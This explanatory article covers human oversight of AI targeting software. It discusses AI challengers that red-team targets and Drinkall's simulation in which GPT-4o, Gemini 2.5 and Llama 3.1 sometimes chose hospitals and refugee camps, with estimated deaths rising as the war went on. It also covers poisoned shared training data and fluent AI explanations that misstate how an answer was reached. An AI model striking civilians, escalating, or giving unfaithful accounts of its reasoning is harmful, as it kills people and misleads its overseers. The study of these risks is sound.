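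A better sorting rule would include facts that do not depend on the old classification, such as the age of the newest image, an unanswered alert, or whether the target can move. A building that nobody has looked at for years would then get the long review however it was classified. Reviewers could also give the full hour to one in 20 of the routine targets, picked at random, which in this example would leave about four minutes for each of the rest.

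### Software that argues against the strike

Summers's most ambitious idea is an AI that works as a live red team and tests every recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. More modestly, software could find relevant precedents or warn that a strike would trouble an ally. He thinks commanders would want this help because a bad strike can end their careers and possibly send them to prison.

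For the launcher in the orchard, a challenger might report that the newest image is nine days old, that the harvest began on Monday and that a farmhouse 80 metres away appears to be occupied. It could do this while the staff choose a weapon, so the search would add almost no delay, but the staff would need time to deal with its objections.

How much time a challenger saves depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes. If the challenger objects to 40 of them and to a tenth of the 950 correct targets, people have 135 objections to examine. At ten minutes each, that takes 22.5 hours, compared with about 167 hours to review all 1,000 targets at the same pace. If it objects to half of the correct targets, there are 515 objections, of which only about 8 per cent are right, and officers will soon learn to dismiss them. In both cases the challenger misses ten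 mistakes, and a reviewer may assume those targets are correct because it didn't object to them.

Political effects are the hardest to review quickly. The law is written down, and sensors can often detect civilians, but only a handful of diplomats may know about a channel for ceasefire talks that took months to set up, and they are unlikely to record it in a database that a targeting program can read.

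### Three models in a simulated war

Drinkall's benchmark gives some idea of how far to trust a language model with such questions. It consists of 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six invented countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country could choose three actions from a list of 30. The list included strikes on five military targets, five "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations, and five civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

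| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The civilian strikes conflict with the rule of distinction. Dual-use strikes can be lawful but need a careful judgement of proportionality. Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate how many deaths each civilian and dual-use strike would cause. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

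In each simulation, six countries take up to three actions on each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252 choices. Random choices would have included about 42 civilian strikes, so all three models mostly avoided them. This is only slightly reassuring, because a staff officer who proposed bombing a hospital even once would probably lose his job. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 could be due to chance, but Llama 3.1 chose civilian targets clearly more often than Gemini 2.5.

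Drinkall acknowledges the study's limits. Half of the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. The estimates of expected deaths are rough, and no human officers played the same game, so nobody knows whether they would have done better. OpenAI, Google and Meta have since replaced all three as their leading models, so the figures are weak evidence of what a new model would do. But old models can stay in military use for longer. Drinkall lists a planning tool that Scale AI built for the US military from Llama 3.

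The benchmark also tests only how models choose targets, so it doesn't show how well they would criticise someone else's choices. A model that sometimes picks a hospital might still object when somebody else proposes one. To find out, testers would have to give models a mix of lawful and unlawful proposals and count both missed errors and false alarms. The mix should include doubtful cases, since clear ones, such as a proposal to bomb a refugee camp, are easy to reject. Testers could also check whether a reviewing model does better when it sees each target without the history of earlier decisions. The rising death figures may reflect a worsening war, but a model that has read two weeks of escalation may also have come to treat it as normal.

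### When both models make the same mistake

A challenger helps most when it goes wrong in different cases from the software it checks. Two models trained alike often go wrong in the same cases. If people mislabelled some long lorries as launchers in the shared training images, both models learn that error. Models from different companies can also share errors, because the companies use much of the same public text and some train one model on another's answers.

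Project Maven had a problem of this kind. Its image recognition was trained on data from the war in Afghanistan and, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until developers added images from there. A second model trained on the Afghan images would probably have failed too, and its agreement would have looked like confirmation. An enemy who slipped false examples into shared training data could cause such a failure on purpose.

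Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. A challenger that misses a fifth of the errors, independently of the first model, leaves 10 undetected. If 30 of the 50 errors come from training the two models share, the challenger misses all 30 and four of the other 20, which leaves 34 undetected.

Buying the challenger from another company gives some independence, but perhaps not much. The three models Drinkall tested came from different companies and differed on civilian strikes, yet they chose dual-use targets at similar rates and all became more harmful as the war went on. Giving the challenger different evidence is likely to help more than changing its supplier. For the school in Minab, an internet search would have helped more than a second review of the target file.

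### Choices the commander never sees

Like Talbert, Annett and Giordano (2026) worry in *Losing the Loop* that software narrows the options before an officer sees them. A challenger does not solve this by itself. If a program discards 190 of 200 possible plans, a challenger that attacks the remaining ten does not test how the program chose those ten.

A planning staff could deal with part of this by checking why the software discarded a few plans, chosen at random. Checking five plans at two minutes each would take ten minutes, which is acceptable in a planned campaign but not when a launcher may leave within that time.

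Summers concedes that questioning the software can use up the time it saved. In the earlier illustration, AI saved 49.5 minutes of analysis, so questioning would have to take at least that long to cancel the gain. Many useful questions, such as when somebody last saw the building, are short.

Annett and Giordano expect much of the burden to come early, while a force is still finding out whether a tool works, and they worry that commanders in a hurry will skip this stage. They also warn against judging the results of strikes with the same data used to select the targets. If software labels a warehouse as an arms depot and then records its destruction as the loss of an arms depot, the software will appear to be right whether or not the warehouse held arms.

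### A record that investigators can follow

After the Kabul strike of 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. Summers fears that this will become impossible if software proposes targets through reasoning nobody can follow. A Senate bill published by govinfo would require weapon systems to record "human operator actions" as well as the data and logic behind each target.

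Most of this record takes reviewers no time, because software can save the data, the model version, its settings, the proposals the model ranked lower and how long each file stayed open. Writing one sentence on why he approved a strike would take a reviewer some time. At 20 seconds per sentence, 1,000 strikes would take about five and a half hours of work, shared among all the reviewers.

A record does not prevent a mistake at the time of the decision, and it can mislead investigators later, because a language model can write a fluent explanation of its answer that does not describe how it reached that answer. Investigators would be better off with the original data and settings, so that they can run the system again with one fact changed. For Minab, they could add the analyst's missing note to the file and see whether the software still proposed the school as a target.

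### More reviewers, and planted mistakes

Adding reviewers is the simplest way to shorten the queue without shortening each review. If 50 proposals arrive every hour and each takes half an hour to review, 25 reviewers must be working at all times, so a cell that runs three shifts a day needs at least 75. This is expensive and cancels some of the staff savings for which Maven is famous. A general who gives the final approval alone can delegate it to several officers, but one may approve what another would reject, and staff will soon learn whom to ask. Occasionally sending two officers the same file, without telling them, would show how much their standards differ.

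Inserting test cases can measure whether reviewers notice errors. Airport security systems add fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A targeting system could insert files with known errors, such as one that identifies a building as a headquarters when its latest photograph shows a children's climbing frame.

Reviewers will probably miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 per cent of their targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Planted errors may therefore keep reviewers alert as well as test them, because they make errors more common.

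Reviewing 20 planted files among 1,000 would take three hours and 20 minutes, at ten minutes each. Twenty files would be too few to judge any one reviewer reliably. A reviewer who caught 15 of them might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent, and if 20 reviewers shared the files, each would see only one. The results for a whole cell over several weeks would be much more reliable.

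The obvious danger is that someone bombs a planted target. To prevent this, the system would have to remove the target's file as soon as a reviewer approved it, before it could reach a firing unit. A force that has already forgotten what putting a launcher on "ready" does should test that step very carefully. Officers may also dismiss a real warning as another test. And planners can plant only the errors they have thought of, so good scores would not show that the cell can catch an unfamiliar one.

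Training helps reviewers know what to look for. Drinkall suggests giving operators benchmark results in a form they can use, so that an officer knows, for example, that his planning tool tends to accept more civilian harm late in a crisis.

### Minimum times and hourly limits

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that must act without delay. The figure is based partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. With less than about three seconds, drivers understand almost nothing, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds.

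Five seconds may be enough to notice that something is badly wrong, but not to find out who lives in a house. The group calls five seconds a bare minimum, and argues in its own paper that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot really process a recommendation and override it. The rule would also not improve the review of target lists, since even the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on a name would have met it.

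Limiting each reviewer to six approvals an hour would allow ten minutes per strike on average. A commander who wanted more strikes would have to find more reviewers. With 20 on duty, a force could still approve 1,000 strikes in about eight hours and 20 minutes, so the limit would restrain an understaffed cell more than a fast campaign with enough reviewers.

Even with an acceptable average, a few approvals could still take only 20 seconds, and an officer could leave a file open without reading it. A strict limit might also stop a unit from defending itself under heavy attack. Exempting self-defence would solve that, and commanders could lift the limit in other cases by signing for it. If they did so every day, the limit would have little effect, but the signatures would still show who had decided to forgo the review time.

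### What governments have adopted

By early December 2026, armed forces had put the older measures into practice, while most of the new ones existed only in bills and proposals.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Advance approval within fixed limits | Established in air defence |
| Higher approval for greater expected civilian harm | American practice in Iraq and Afghanistan |
| Records of how systems select targets | In the Senate committee's bill, not law |
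| Reports of AI failures | In the House and Senate committee bills, not law |
| Guidelines for AI that recommends targets | In the House committee's version, not law |
| International rules on autonomous weapons | Two more years of work agreed |

The main American rule is still Directive 3000.09, and specialists read it differently. Annett and Giordano write that it mandates human involvement in every operational use of AI systems. The Arms Control Association notes that its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition. The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI to apply lethal force without such judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). To give the phrase some content, the draft would require, among other things, that operators receive enough data to monitor the system.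 It would also have the Pentagon's test office check how systems cope with an enemy who adapts to them.

MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme in the House bill to report and fix AI failures. The provision closest to the problem of target lists comes from the House committee. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would require guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including the development of targets. The guidelines would cover decision-support systems, which Directive 3000.09 appears to leave out.

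International talks have moved more slowly. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva in November. They agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in October. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

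The delay matters for people near the front. Cole and Wilkinson cite a report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, apparently the first such case documented in that war. But *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the talks concern only autonomous weapons. A treaty limited to them could ban that drone and still leave an officer only 20 seconds to approve a name that software had put on a list.
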